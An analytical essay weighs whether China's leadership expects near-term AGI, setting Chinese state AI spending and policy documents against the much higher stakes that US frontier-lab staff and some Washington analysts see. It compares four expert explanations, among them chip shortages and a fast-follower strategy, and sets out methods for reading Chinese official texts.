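# Has Beijing Woken Up to AI? Judging the Gap Between Chinese State Investment and the Stakes US Researchers See

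## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

China and the United States build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments call the technology vital to national power. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, they agree that the country with the most powerful AI will set global standards and win the coming decades economically and militarily. But they seem to mean different things by AI. Officials in Beijing talk mostly about adopting AI in factories, laboratories, schools and hospitals. Much of the American industry, with some support in Washington, is trying to be the first to build a machine that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Xi Jinping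 sees AI as something that enables a huge number of industries, while Americans fit each new development into a story about how close human-level AI has come.

At a Washington think-tank event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked from the audience why the American lead in AI had not done more to destabilise relations between the US and China. He said that if he were Xi and heard what the leading American labs say about AI transforming the economy, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, thought this the most important question of the session. The panel largely left it unanswered.

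China's level of AI spending could have several explanations. Xi may not believe the labs' claims about the stakes, or he may believe them but lack the chips to act on them. He may expect Chinese firms to copy American inventions at a fraction of the cost, or he may doubt that being first brings lasting power. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside because each would lead China to spend less on the most advanced AI than many American researchers would in its place.

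### The ideas behind the American expectation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as humans, but working definitions vary. *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes systems that match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in 2024 of systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", a phrase that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted and criticised in *AI #91*. AI could master most tasks years before it masters every task, so two people may agree about what the machines will do and still disagree about whether AGI is near.

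Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A person can expect AGI without expecting ASI to follow. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, gives the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is likely within years and worth very large investment now.

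The usual explanation of how AGI could lead to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. This might cause an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in AI ability. An invented example shows why this changes the value of a lead. Suppose a lab needs twelve months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. New generations arrive at months 12, 18, 21 and 22.5. A rival that starts six months later on the same path is one generation behind at month 18 and three behind at month 22.5, although its delay is still six months. Now suppose each discovery is harder than the last, by just enough to cancel the gain in speed. Generations then keep arriving every twelve months, and the rival never falls more than one behind.

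Researchers disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth. METR (2025), a US organisation that measures what AI systems can do, saw reasons to think that automating AI research would transform the economy, but acknowledged that others are sceptical. It ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, partly to find where they disagreed most.

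A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that one state could impose its will on all others. Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds a version of this idea, in which a China with superintelligence could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan doubts it and says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept. This matters because a government could expect AGI, or even superintelligence, and still think it could survive coming second.

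Someone who accepts the whole chain has good reason to spend heavily and early. Training and running AI takes compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres). A country that wants a lot of it in three years has to start on the buildings and power supply well before then. Money spent after a rival's loop has begun buys less. If losing means permanent subordination, even a modest chance of it can justify enormous spending. American companies act at least partly on this reasoning. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion.

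If one link fails, the calculation changes. Chips improve every year, and methods spread through published papers and departing staff. A fast follower lets other developers prove that a method works, then copies it quickly and cheaply, without paying for the failed experiments. For a government that expects steady progress rather than an intelligence explosion, waiting can be the better investment.

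### American opinion is itself divided

The phrase "the stakes US researchers see" covers a wide range of views. Staff at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, hold the most dramatic ones. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked employees of Anthropic, one of those labs, and US adults mostly the same questions. They found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff think that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job, a view that 5% of US workers share.

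A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that researchers polled 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026 and that the two groups see today's AI similarly. When the researchers ran each group's answers through Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for the staff and 5.4% for the public. People who expect 17.1% growth will find most governments' AI budgets small.

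*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates, from a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If so, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives rough estimates of a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

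The gap between 2030 and 2050 doesn't directly measure disagreement, because the two surveys asked about different things. Making a single great discovery is a narrower achievement than outperforming strong professionals in every desk job at an acceptable price, so one person could consistently expect the discovery in 2030 and AGI two decades later. Anthropic's employees may also lean early, since they chose to work at a company built around rapid progress and many gain if it succeeds. The panel may lean late. The institute asked it to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The group medians ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the poll had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One benchmark is weak evidence for moving a date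 in the 2040s, but the panel's expectations of AI's impact had also risen over the previous nine months.

There is a similar split in Washington. In November 2024 the US-China commission's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who complained that the commission had not weighed any trade-offs or tried to persuade anyone. He also quotes the commentator Samuel Hammond, who feared that an official American race might push China towards pre-emptive action over Taiwan if it thought it was losing. Mowshowitz himself thought that the case for such a project had not been made and that the idea was at best premature.

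These differing forecasts affect how to judge Beijing. A Chinese leader who privately expects AGI in about 2050 roughly agrees with the median expert on the institute's panel, though not with the prevailing view inside Anthropic, which is far from that date.

### Four claims inside "woken up"

The wording goes back at least to December 2024, when The Diplomat (2024), a magazine on Asian affairs, reported the impressions of Benjamin Todd, an AI commentator who had recently visited China. Todd said many researchers felt that Beijing had yet to "wake up" to the importance of advances in AI. He suggested that more government investment could close much of the remaining gap with the United States, though no one was sure what would bring it about. The article also quotes Mowshowitz, who wrote that China "is very much not acting like the stakes are as high" as many American researchers think they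 are.

This is limited evidence. It is a magazine's summary of a visitor's summary of what researchers felt, and researchers anywhere tend to think the state should fund their field. It also predates January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model and drew the leadership's attention. Describing Beijing as asleep also presumes that AGI is near, which is disputed in the United States. If AGI is decades away, a leadership that puts its money into robots and factory software has understood the stakes all along.

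It helps to replace the metaphor with four separate claims.

1. China's leaders believe that AI is important. Speeches and plans bear directly on this, and it is the easiest of the four to establish.
2. China's leaders believe that AGI is near. Here the evidence would have to be leaders, or advisers they listen to, describing human-level systems and attaching dates to them. Praise for AI in general does not count, and the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI".
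3. The state spends accordingly. The money would have to go where a believer in AGI would put it, above all into compute and the training of frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time.
4. The state organises for a race. China has a name for this, the whole-nation system: concentrating state resources on one strategic goal, as it did with the atomic bomb.

In 2017, the first claim was true of China but the second was not. That year the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, and ministries, research institutions, local governments and companies all put resources behind it. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the leaders of the time understood AI mainly through particular applications, such as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and industrial automation. They saw it as similar to 5G mobile networks, another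 sector in which state-led investment had worked. A large national effort on AI therefore does not prove that anyone in charge expects AGI.

Wanting AGI is also different from expecting it soon. A report on the city of Wuhan by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists China's national government among those that share the goal of building AGI. According to an article in The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, most of the country's influential policy advisers remain unconvinced that AGI is imminent.

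Meetings with China's leaders are weaker evidence of state spending than they look. Xi and Premier Li Qiang met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, but that doesn't commit the state to funding his work towards AGI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate about this between a believer and a sceptic in *An anon asks the question*. The sceptic grants that the meetings mattered as a signal of support for private business, but points out that the leaders meet many technology companies every year and gave the most prestigious seats to hardware firms such as Huawei and BYD.

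Actual spending is also hard to interpret, because people who expect AGI by different routes will buy different things. Many Western scientists regard large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the most promising path. CSET's work on embodied AI finds a broader view in China, where national and local governments back research into intelligence that develops through interaction between a body, a brain and an environment. A robotics subsidy could therefore be ordinary industrial policy or a bet on AGI, and the amount alone does not show which.

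The American commission's proposal is a concrete example of the kind of organisation to look for. The commission asked for multiyear government contracts with leading AI and data-centre companies, and for a defence priority rating that, as Ball explained, would put the government first in line for chips and computing services. The Chinese counterpart might be an order to pool scarce chips under one command. Mowshowitz added that a real Manhattan Project would be kept secret. Public silence is therefore weak evidence against a secret programme, but it is stronger evidence against a very large one, because the chips, electricity and well-known scientists it needed would be hard for outsiders to miss.

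### Who decides in China

"Beijing" refers to several layers of authority. The Communist Party sets the direction through Xi, the seven-member Standing Committee and the wider Politburo of about two dozen officials. The State Council, under Premier Li, turns this into national plans. Ministries write the targets and funding rules, while provinces and cities supply much of the money and compete to show results. A leader's phrase gains force as these bodies develop it into policy. Li used "AI+" in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024, the State Council issued detailed guidance on it in August 2025, and an "AI + Manufacturing" initiative followed. Sometimes the plan comes first and is carried out after a leader endorses it. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* credits a Politburo session that Xi led in 2018 with putting the 2017 plan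 into operation.

Each layer has its own reasons to act, so the source of a document matters as much as its wording. The Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. Their support is evidence of what the city and the ministry wanted, and only indirectly of what the Politburo believed. Ideas also pass from researchers to leaders. Nover's *China worries about falling behind on AI* relays a report that researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a separate body, warned Li that China was falling far behind the United States. Such a warning can reach a premier long before it appears in a plan or a budget.

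## How experts read the gap

Specialists have offered four main explanations for how China's government behaves. The table sets them against the four claims inside "woken up".

| Explanation | Leaders think AI is important | Leaders think AGI is near | The state spends accordingly | The state organises for a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing has not grasped the stakes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Beijing has bet on a different technology | Yes | No, or they think it matters little who gets there first | Heavily, but on adoption | No |
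| Beijing is already pursuing AGI | Yes | Attainable, with no date given | Yes | Yes |
| China lacks the means | Yes | Companies yes, leaders perhaps | As far as it can | For chips, yes |

People who give the top two explanations agree on nearly everything about Beijing's beliefs and conduct. They disagree about whether Beijing is making a mistake. That depends on how soon AGI comes and how long a lead in it lasts, which evidence about China alone cannot settle. The analysts who say Beijing is pursuing AGI also do not show that its leaders expect it soon.

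### Beijing has not grasped the stakes

Dean Ball, who criticised the US-China commission's Manhattan Project proposal, later became the main drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in December 2025, he said that China "doesn't strike me as being that AGI-pilled", and thanked God for it. He argued that catching up is harder for a country that joins late, so a leadership that became convinced late and felt far behind might do something dangerous. Ball said this was his opinion as an analyst and not based on inside information. If he is right, Beijing may tolerate the American lead because it does not think the lead matters much, which would answer Harry Krejsa's question about why the lead has not destabilised relations.

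ChinaTalk had made a fuller case in early 2025, in a staged debate over whether China is racing to AGI. The believer cites the chip funds of 2014, the 2017 plan and Xi's 2018 remarks on AI's importance. The sceptic accepts all of this but questions what the money bought. For instance, a $300 million "AI megaproject" financed dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry later included AGI in a funding round, it had in mind data centres with 1,024 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) and listed AGI beside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces.

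Sceptics also point to delays that a government in a hurry would not have imposed. Baidu had a chatbot to demonstrate in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license it. They also cite Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission and said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". Believers dismiss his statement as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington.

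ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won the debate, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. It assessed only China's intentions, not its abilities, and warned that the arguments dated from early 2025 and could change.

It is nevertheless hard to believe that the people running China's technology policy haven't heard the argument about AGI by now. Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 of a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". That autumn Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, gave a 25-minute public talk on how AGI would lead to a superintelligence that improves itself.

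A defender of this explanation could still argue that China's leaders know what the labs predict but have never based a decision on it. Washington had also heard the argument for years before it shaped policy, and Ball told 80,000 Hours that American academics are "still not AGI-pilled". This weaker version would be refuted by a large central effort to train frontier models, or by a record of the leadership weighing a fast takeoff and deciding that it did not call for a race. Such a record would show judgement where Ball sees inattention. A November 2026 article in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* comes closer to this second kind of evidence. According to jacquesthibs, it warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", though some readers take this as the journal's own view.

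### Beijing has bet on a different technology

Ball himself supplied much of the rival explanation. He called the obsession with AGI a peculiarly "Anglo" phenomenon that suits American strengths in cloud computing and finance. China, he said, is playing to its strengths by putting intelligence into cars, robots, sensors and cameras, which it can make cheaply in huge numbers. If China chose this approach deliberately, it makes little sense to say that Beijing hasn't woken up to AI.

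Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, gives the most developed version in *Does China care about AGI?*, a February 2026 essay in his newsletter High Capacity. He finds it puzzling that the two governments see roughly the same stakes in quantum computing, fusion and space but not in AI. He offers three reasons for the difference.

One explanation for the gap is doubt about the pace of progress. Many American technology leaders believe that adding compute to today's language models will lead to AGI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Chan found no forecasts this fast from Chinese technology leaders. He notes that Chinese policy documents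 set dates for adopting AI but not for an explosive rise in its capabilities. The closest to an American-style warning came from a senior DeepSeek researcher, who said AI might take over human work in 10 to 20 years. That is slow by Anthropic's standards but somewhat earlier than the median date that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for AGI, so doubt about the pace does not by itself put China outside the range of informed opinion.

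Chan's next reason is that Chinese discussions of AGI lack the American assumption that the winner takes all. He quotes Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, as saying that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they have in electric vehicles and manufacturing. Yang Qiang, another speaker at the same summit, similarly noted that the internet began in the United States and Chinese companies turned it into products such as WeChat. Both men are technologists, so their remarks are indirect evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

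The bet on catching up has some support from recent history. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. It adds that competitors can and will replicate AGI, and that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But Moscow ended that monopoly with a crash state programme, and China does not seem to have one for AGI.

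A fast follower also needs access to the models it copies. Chinese labs improve their models partly through distillation, which means training them on the outputs of stronger ones. In his April 2026 testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan said that distillation helps only up to a point and that American companies were working together to block it. He also credited Chinese labs with real innovations of their own. If an American lab stopped selling its best model and used it only to speed up its own research, a fast follower would see less of what it had to match, just when delay would hurt it most. Anyone who relies on catching up is betting that this will not happen, or that Chinese researchers could make the same advances unaided.

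The remaining reason is that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. "Nobody 'won' the internet", Chan writes; what mattered was who made the most of it over decades. He compares the AI+ initiative, which aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, to the Internet+ initiative of 2015. American Affairs, a US policy journal, calls the general-purpose view perhaps the most influential Chinese view of AI and says Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers* states it best. This view also fits with CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which says Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

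The comparison with electricity assumes part of what it is meant to prove. Electricity changed every industry but did not design better power stations. If AI can design better AI, it could be a general-purpose technology and also one in which an early lead grows. American believers in AGI rarely deny that AI will be useful in factories, but they think it will also help improve AI itself.

Each of Chan's reasons would be enough on its own to keep Beijing from racing, so evidence that Xi expects AGI soon would refute only Chan's point about timelines.

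In September 2026, Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit each development into their story about AGI, while China's leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". He said American safety researchers have long been drawn to their conclusion, but did not say they were wrong.

Sheehan also says that AI is "far and away the technology they care the most about". That goes further than ChinaTalk, which in early 2025 described AI as one priority among many. It also fits poorly with Thompson's heading, which presents AI as one of several Chinese bets alongside cars and energy. If Sheehan is right, Beijing no longer neglects AI, and the gap reflects a disagreement about what AI is for. His account also gives no reason to expect the present policy to last, because leaders with no fixed view of AGI can change their minds more easily if the evidence for it becomes strong.

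Chinese scholars describe the difference in similar terms. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai compares the two countries in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Lu calls the American approach "model-centric" because it concentrates resources on a few companies and on making models more capable. Lu says China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state builds computing networks and data systems, opens up settings for using AI and leaves room for several technical approaches. Lu thinks the American approach brings faster breakthroughs but a greater risk of getting locked into one method, while the Chinese approach is steadier but takes more coordination and makes breakthroughs hard to time.

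Lu's essay calls AGI a strategic asset that markets alone will not develop well, and says it should be built into the country's development as it emerges. The essay is useful evidence of how a well-placed Chinese scholar makes sense of the policy, but weaker evidence of why leaders chose it, because a scholar looking back can see a strategy in things ministries did for many separate reasons. The Tsinghua University centre that published the collection also runs a long-standing dialogue with Brookings, so the contributors knew that Americans would read it.

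A less flattering reading is that China may see the future in factories because it has many of them and is short of advanced chips. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, thinks each side's vision of AGI reflects what it already has. Chinese researchers tend to imagine general intelligence growing slowly out of robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans tend to imagine a sudden explosion in software. Chan partly concedes the point. He told Congress that limited access to compute and capital had shaped China's priorities, along with Beijing's policy aims.

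How Beijing responds when it can buy more chips helps show whether a shortage of them is holding it back from racing towards AGI or it has other priorities. Chan argues that if Beijing were sprinting towards AGI, it would have rushed to let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, and that it instead hesitated in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. This suggests that Beijing has other priorities, although a patient government that believed in AGI might also accept a slower start in exchange for chips that Washington cannot cut off. Chan says he would reconsider if Beijing changed course on imports, took over companies' data centres to pool their compute, or stopped promoting open models.

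### Beijing is already pursuing AGI

Writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, Matthew Johnson argued that Beijing is pursuing AGI and adoption together, with frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment as the "two inseparable pillars" of its strategy. Deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, and breakthroughs bring capabilities that foreigners cannot take away. On this view, the money going into factory software is half of the plan and is not evidence against an interest in AGI.

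Johnson's case begins with the 2017 plan, which named general AI models and theory among its research targets. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of the AI frontier. Local governments followed, starting with an institute for general AI in Beijing in 2020. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition that drew more than 120 companies, and another in Anhui drew over 300 teams, some of which could win large provincial subsidies. In April 2025 Shanghai set out a programme that divided AGI into subfields, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. That same month Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. In August the State Council issued its AI+ guidance, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

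Johnson concludes that Beijing treats AGI as attainable and has mobilised ministries, elite laboratories and companies to reach it, under what the Party calls the "new national system". He therefore accepts claims about spending and organisation that contradict the previous two explanations.

Johnson's evidence is better for the provinces than for the leadership. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and he calls the April 2025 Politburo session a "tacit endorsement". The industry ministry's instructions of June 2025, which he regards as a turning point, mention "general large models" alongside "industry-specific" ones. That sounds like the ordinary distinction between a general-purpose model and one built for a task such as inspecting steel. Chan looked at the same AI+ policy and Politburo session and found no direct reference to AGI in either. Johnson also takes Eddie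 Wu's talk as a sign of what the Party-state believes, although Wu runs a private company that sells cloud services.

Even the local programmes may focus less on AGI than their titles suggest. ChinaTalk's believer cites the AGI initiatives of Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, and the sceptic replies that their fine print is mostly about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. Provinces compete for the central government's favour, so they can put a fashionable term in a plan's title without much commitment to it.

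Johnson's defenders gained some evidence in 2026, when national policy moved in the direction he had described. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), the plan for 2026 to 2030 is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But if the first such mention came in March 2026, his claim that AGI was an explicit national goal in 2025 is hard to support. In the June collection, Lu still held that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept. Much of this disagreement depends on how to translate one Chinese term.

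Johnson's thesis can be tested against his expectation that Beijing would set "more prescriptive targets on compute, model capability, and agent deployment" in the short run. Targets for compute and deployment would be consistent with almost any explanation, since every country wants more of both. A national target for model capability, such as a date by which models should match expert researchers, would be hard to explain without an interest in AGI. If the plans of the next few years contain only adoption targets, one of the two pillars of his thesis will have been wrong.

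William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET reach a similar conclusion from research papers and institutes. They told Mercy Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms for AGI used interchangeably. They said both sides are "talking the same endgame". An earlier CSET study of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 found that most concerned routine applications, but enough dealt with forerunners of AGI that it concluded China's stated aim was genuine.

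Hannas and Chang also see "major divergences" in how the two countries work towards that goal. In a December 2025 CSET report with Valentin Weber and Daniel Chou, they describe embodied AI as one of China's paths to AGI. If so, counting only large GPU clusters would miss part of the Chinese effort.

The theory is hard to test because robotics spending is ambiguous, and the alternative route to AGI may not work. ChinaTalk's sceptic says that many past AI research programmes were expected to produce AGI but failed. One useful check is whether a state institute still receives support for basic research if its robots sell well but show no progress towards general intelligence. Continued support would favour Hannas and Chang, while pressure to drop the research would suggest that the real motive was commercial.

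Their evidence concerns what China wants to build, and it leaves open when anyone in charge expects to have it.

### China wants more than its chips and capital allow

In the ChinaTalk debate, the believer argues that China lacks 100,000-GPU clusters because American export controls have kept the chips out: "If they had the chips, they'd build the clusters." Export controls are government limits on what companies may sell abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep its most advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, away from China.

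For companies, this explanation has the best evidence of the four. Chan testified that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, lack compute because of the controls and because they have much less capital than their American rivals. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main annual AI conference, calls compute a real constraint with real workarounds. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites this as evidence that Chinese finance lacked AGI fever, but it is equally good evidence that a founder who wanted AGI could not easily raise the money for it.

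It is much less clear whether the government is in the same position. The sceptic notes that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000. These chips ended up scattered across small and often underused data centres. The sceptic argues that the real bottleneck is belief, because someone who expected AGI soon would have pulled the chips together.

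The raw number overstates China's position, because the best Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's in processing performance and memory, as Chan told Congress. The owners of scattered chips may also not want to share them, but the whole-nation system exists to make unwilling owners pool their resources. If Beijing has not used that system, a shortage of chips is only part of the reason.

The believer and the sceptic also disagree about money. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of financing for AI over five years, and its chairman named computing centres in China's eight designated hubs as a priority. The believer sees this as a sign of commitment. The sceptic notes that the programme also covers robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and doubts that cautious state bankers would risk much on speculative research. The sceptic's argument is stronger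 here, since a general programme for the AI industry would look much the same whether or not its designers had heard of AGI.

Semiconductors are the one area where Beijing has clearly organised for a race. Chan calls the effort "Manhattan Project-like" and says the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the American controls. A government that expected AGI and lacked chips would start this way, but so would one that feared only for its telephone networks and weapons. The timing fits the second motive better. China set out to lead in semiconductors in 2014, years before chatbots, and by Chan's account the decisive push came from American sanctions on Huawei and then from the controls of 2022 and 2023. Still, the chip programme shows that the leadership can concentrate resources, which makes the lack of a comparable programme for training models more significant.

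This explanation would be wrong if good chips were available in China and nobody hurried to use them. A mixed result is also possible, and Beijing's hesitation over the H200 may be a sign of one. If companies try to buy every chip they can while officials restrict them, then a lack of means explains only the companies' position, and the government is holding back by choice.

### Projection and its opposite

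Chan warns that people in Washington tend to project their own attitudes onto Beijing and assume that if America is racing to AGI, China must be too. A good deal of evidence supports this. Garrison Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence behind the US-China commission's proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project "threadbare". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, describes the story of a US-China race as powerful but misleading in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). He thinks the real race is among American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Companies that want lighter regulation or cheaper electricity have an obvious interest in portraying China as a relentless rival.

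Projection explains why an American might believe on poor evidence that China is racing, but the belief could still be true. ChinaTalk's editor, Jordan Schneider, suggested to Thompson as a "hot take" that the science fiction AI builders read when young shaped their hopes. That wouldn't show their hopes are wrong either, since a forecast picked up from a novel can turn out to be right.

The claim that Washington projects its own views onto Beijing also treats Washington as more united than it is. Chan says the "race to the bomb" logic strongly influenced key officials in the Biden administration. But The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that Ball drafted the AI Action Plan hoping that Washington would one day take AGI more seriously, reread the plan and understand it. If the main drafter of American AI policy thought his own readers had not yet grasped the stakes,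 Beijing's failure to act on them is less surprising. Chan also calls the United States the outlier and says China's view of AI is closer to that of much of the world. That fairly describes attitudes, but most of the world has no frontier labs whose founders talk of building AGI.

The opposite mistake is to treat silence about AGI as disbelief in it. Xi did not mention AGI at the April 2025 Politburo session. Chan counts this as a sign that AGI is not the focus, while Johnson reads the rest of Xi's remarks as tacit support. The strength of the silence as evidence depends on how likely a leader who expected AGI would be to say so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 30% belief that China's leaders expect AGI soon, and that leaders who do not expect it would keep silent 95% of the time. Silence should then lower the observer's belief to about 21% if leaders who do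 expect AGI soon would keep silent 60% of the time, but to about 4% if they would do so only 10% of the time.

Chan argues for the lower figure on the grounds that AGI is evidently not a taboo subject, since local governments and state think tanks use the Chinese term for it openly and company founders are free to announce that they mean to build it. But a head of state has good reasons to be more guarded than a start-up founder. If Xi said publicly that AGI was near, he might frighten workers and give Washington a reason to tighten export controls. His silence about dates is therefore modest evidence, and decisions about chips and data centres deserve more weight because they are expensive to fake.

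Americans may also miss Chinese concern about AI because it centers on a different danger. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing has a more immediate fear of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue machines. A leadership with that fear could take AI extremely seriously and respond with censorship and licensing, which wouldn't show up in a count of GPUs.

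### Who moved in 2026

Thompson wrote in September 2026 that several AI experts had long insisted China was not AGI-pilled, "but that certainty is weakening". He cites Ball's interview as an example of the old certainty, though Ball was more tentative than that. Thompson gives two reasons for the change. A leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May showed Liang devoted to building AGI, and Chinese researchers were publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own self-improvement. Both reasons concern companies and scientists, and Thompson adds that it remains unclear whether the government sees AI as central to future power the way Americans do.

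The press has shifted in the same way. The Wire China published Ó hÉigeartaigh's article in September 2025. In 2026, after the release of two powerful Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, it ran an article that called the idea of a China that is "not AGI-pilled" a misconception. The article said analysts had wrongly inferred from Beijing's enthusiasm for deployment that it lacked interest in the frontier. Johnson had made a similar complaint the year before. The two models are good evidence that Chinese labs haven't given up on the frontier, but they provide little evidence about the Politburo's views.

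Specialists have changed their views less. Chan told Congress in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI", a more categorical statement than anything in his February essay. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks Chinese firms are more convinced of AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe, but in September he still called himself an outlier. Ball has joined OpenAI, which has a stake in how Americans see the race.

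Jacob Stokes (2026) offers the most careful revision in *Superpowers and AGI*, an August report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes examined China's behaviour through four lenses of his own and concluded that the truth was a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. He found that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. He also doubts that building AGI first would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. His position is unusual because he sees Beijing's interest rising without assuming that a fully convinced Beijing would be right to stake everything on the race.

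ChinAI is a newsletter that translates and summarises Chinese writing on AI. Its *Around the Horn (26th episode)* describes an essay by Ruixiang Li of Xiamen University under a title that calls America's AI ambitions a "major wake-up call" for China. Li argues that the American AI giants have become almost sovereign powers with influence over every kind of public policy. Rather than urging China to outspend them, he wants it to follow a different model that protects national sovereignty and keeps private AI companies from overriding the public interest. A leadership that took his advice would be fully aware of AI's power, but its first move might be to tighten its hold on the companies that most want to build AGI.

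## How to read what the leadership says about general AI

Matthew Johnson and Kyle Chan have read largely the same official texts but disagree about Beijing's interest in AGI. Both can find support in the texts, because officials from many ministries help draft China's plans and nearly every priority gets a sentence. A reader can judge which sentences matter by checking who issued the text, how far it binds officials, whether later texts repeat the priority, and what officials have to deliver.

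### Four checks on an official text

The Party outranks the state, so its documents rank above the government's. After the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for 2026 to 2030, Xi called them the "guiding document" (纲领性文件) for the period. His speech is reprinted in the Beijing Municipal Education Commission's *2026年两委机关理论学习摘编* (2026), a study reader for officials. The government then based its own five-year plan on the recommendations. State Council opinions rank below the plan, followed by ministry action plans and provincial plans.

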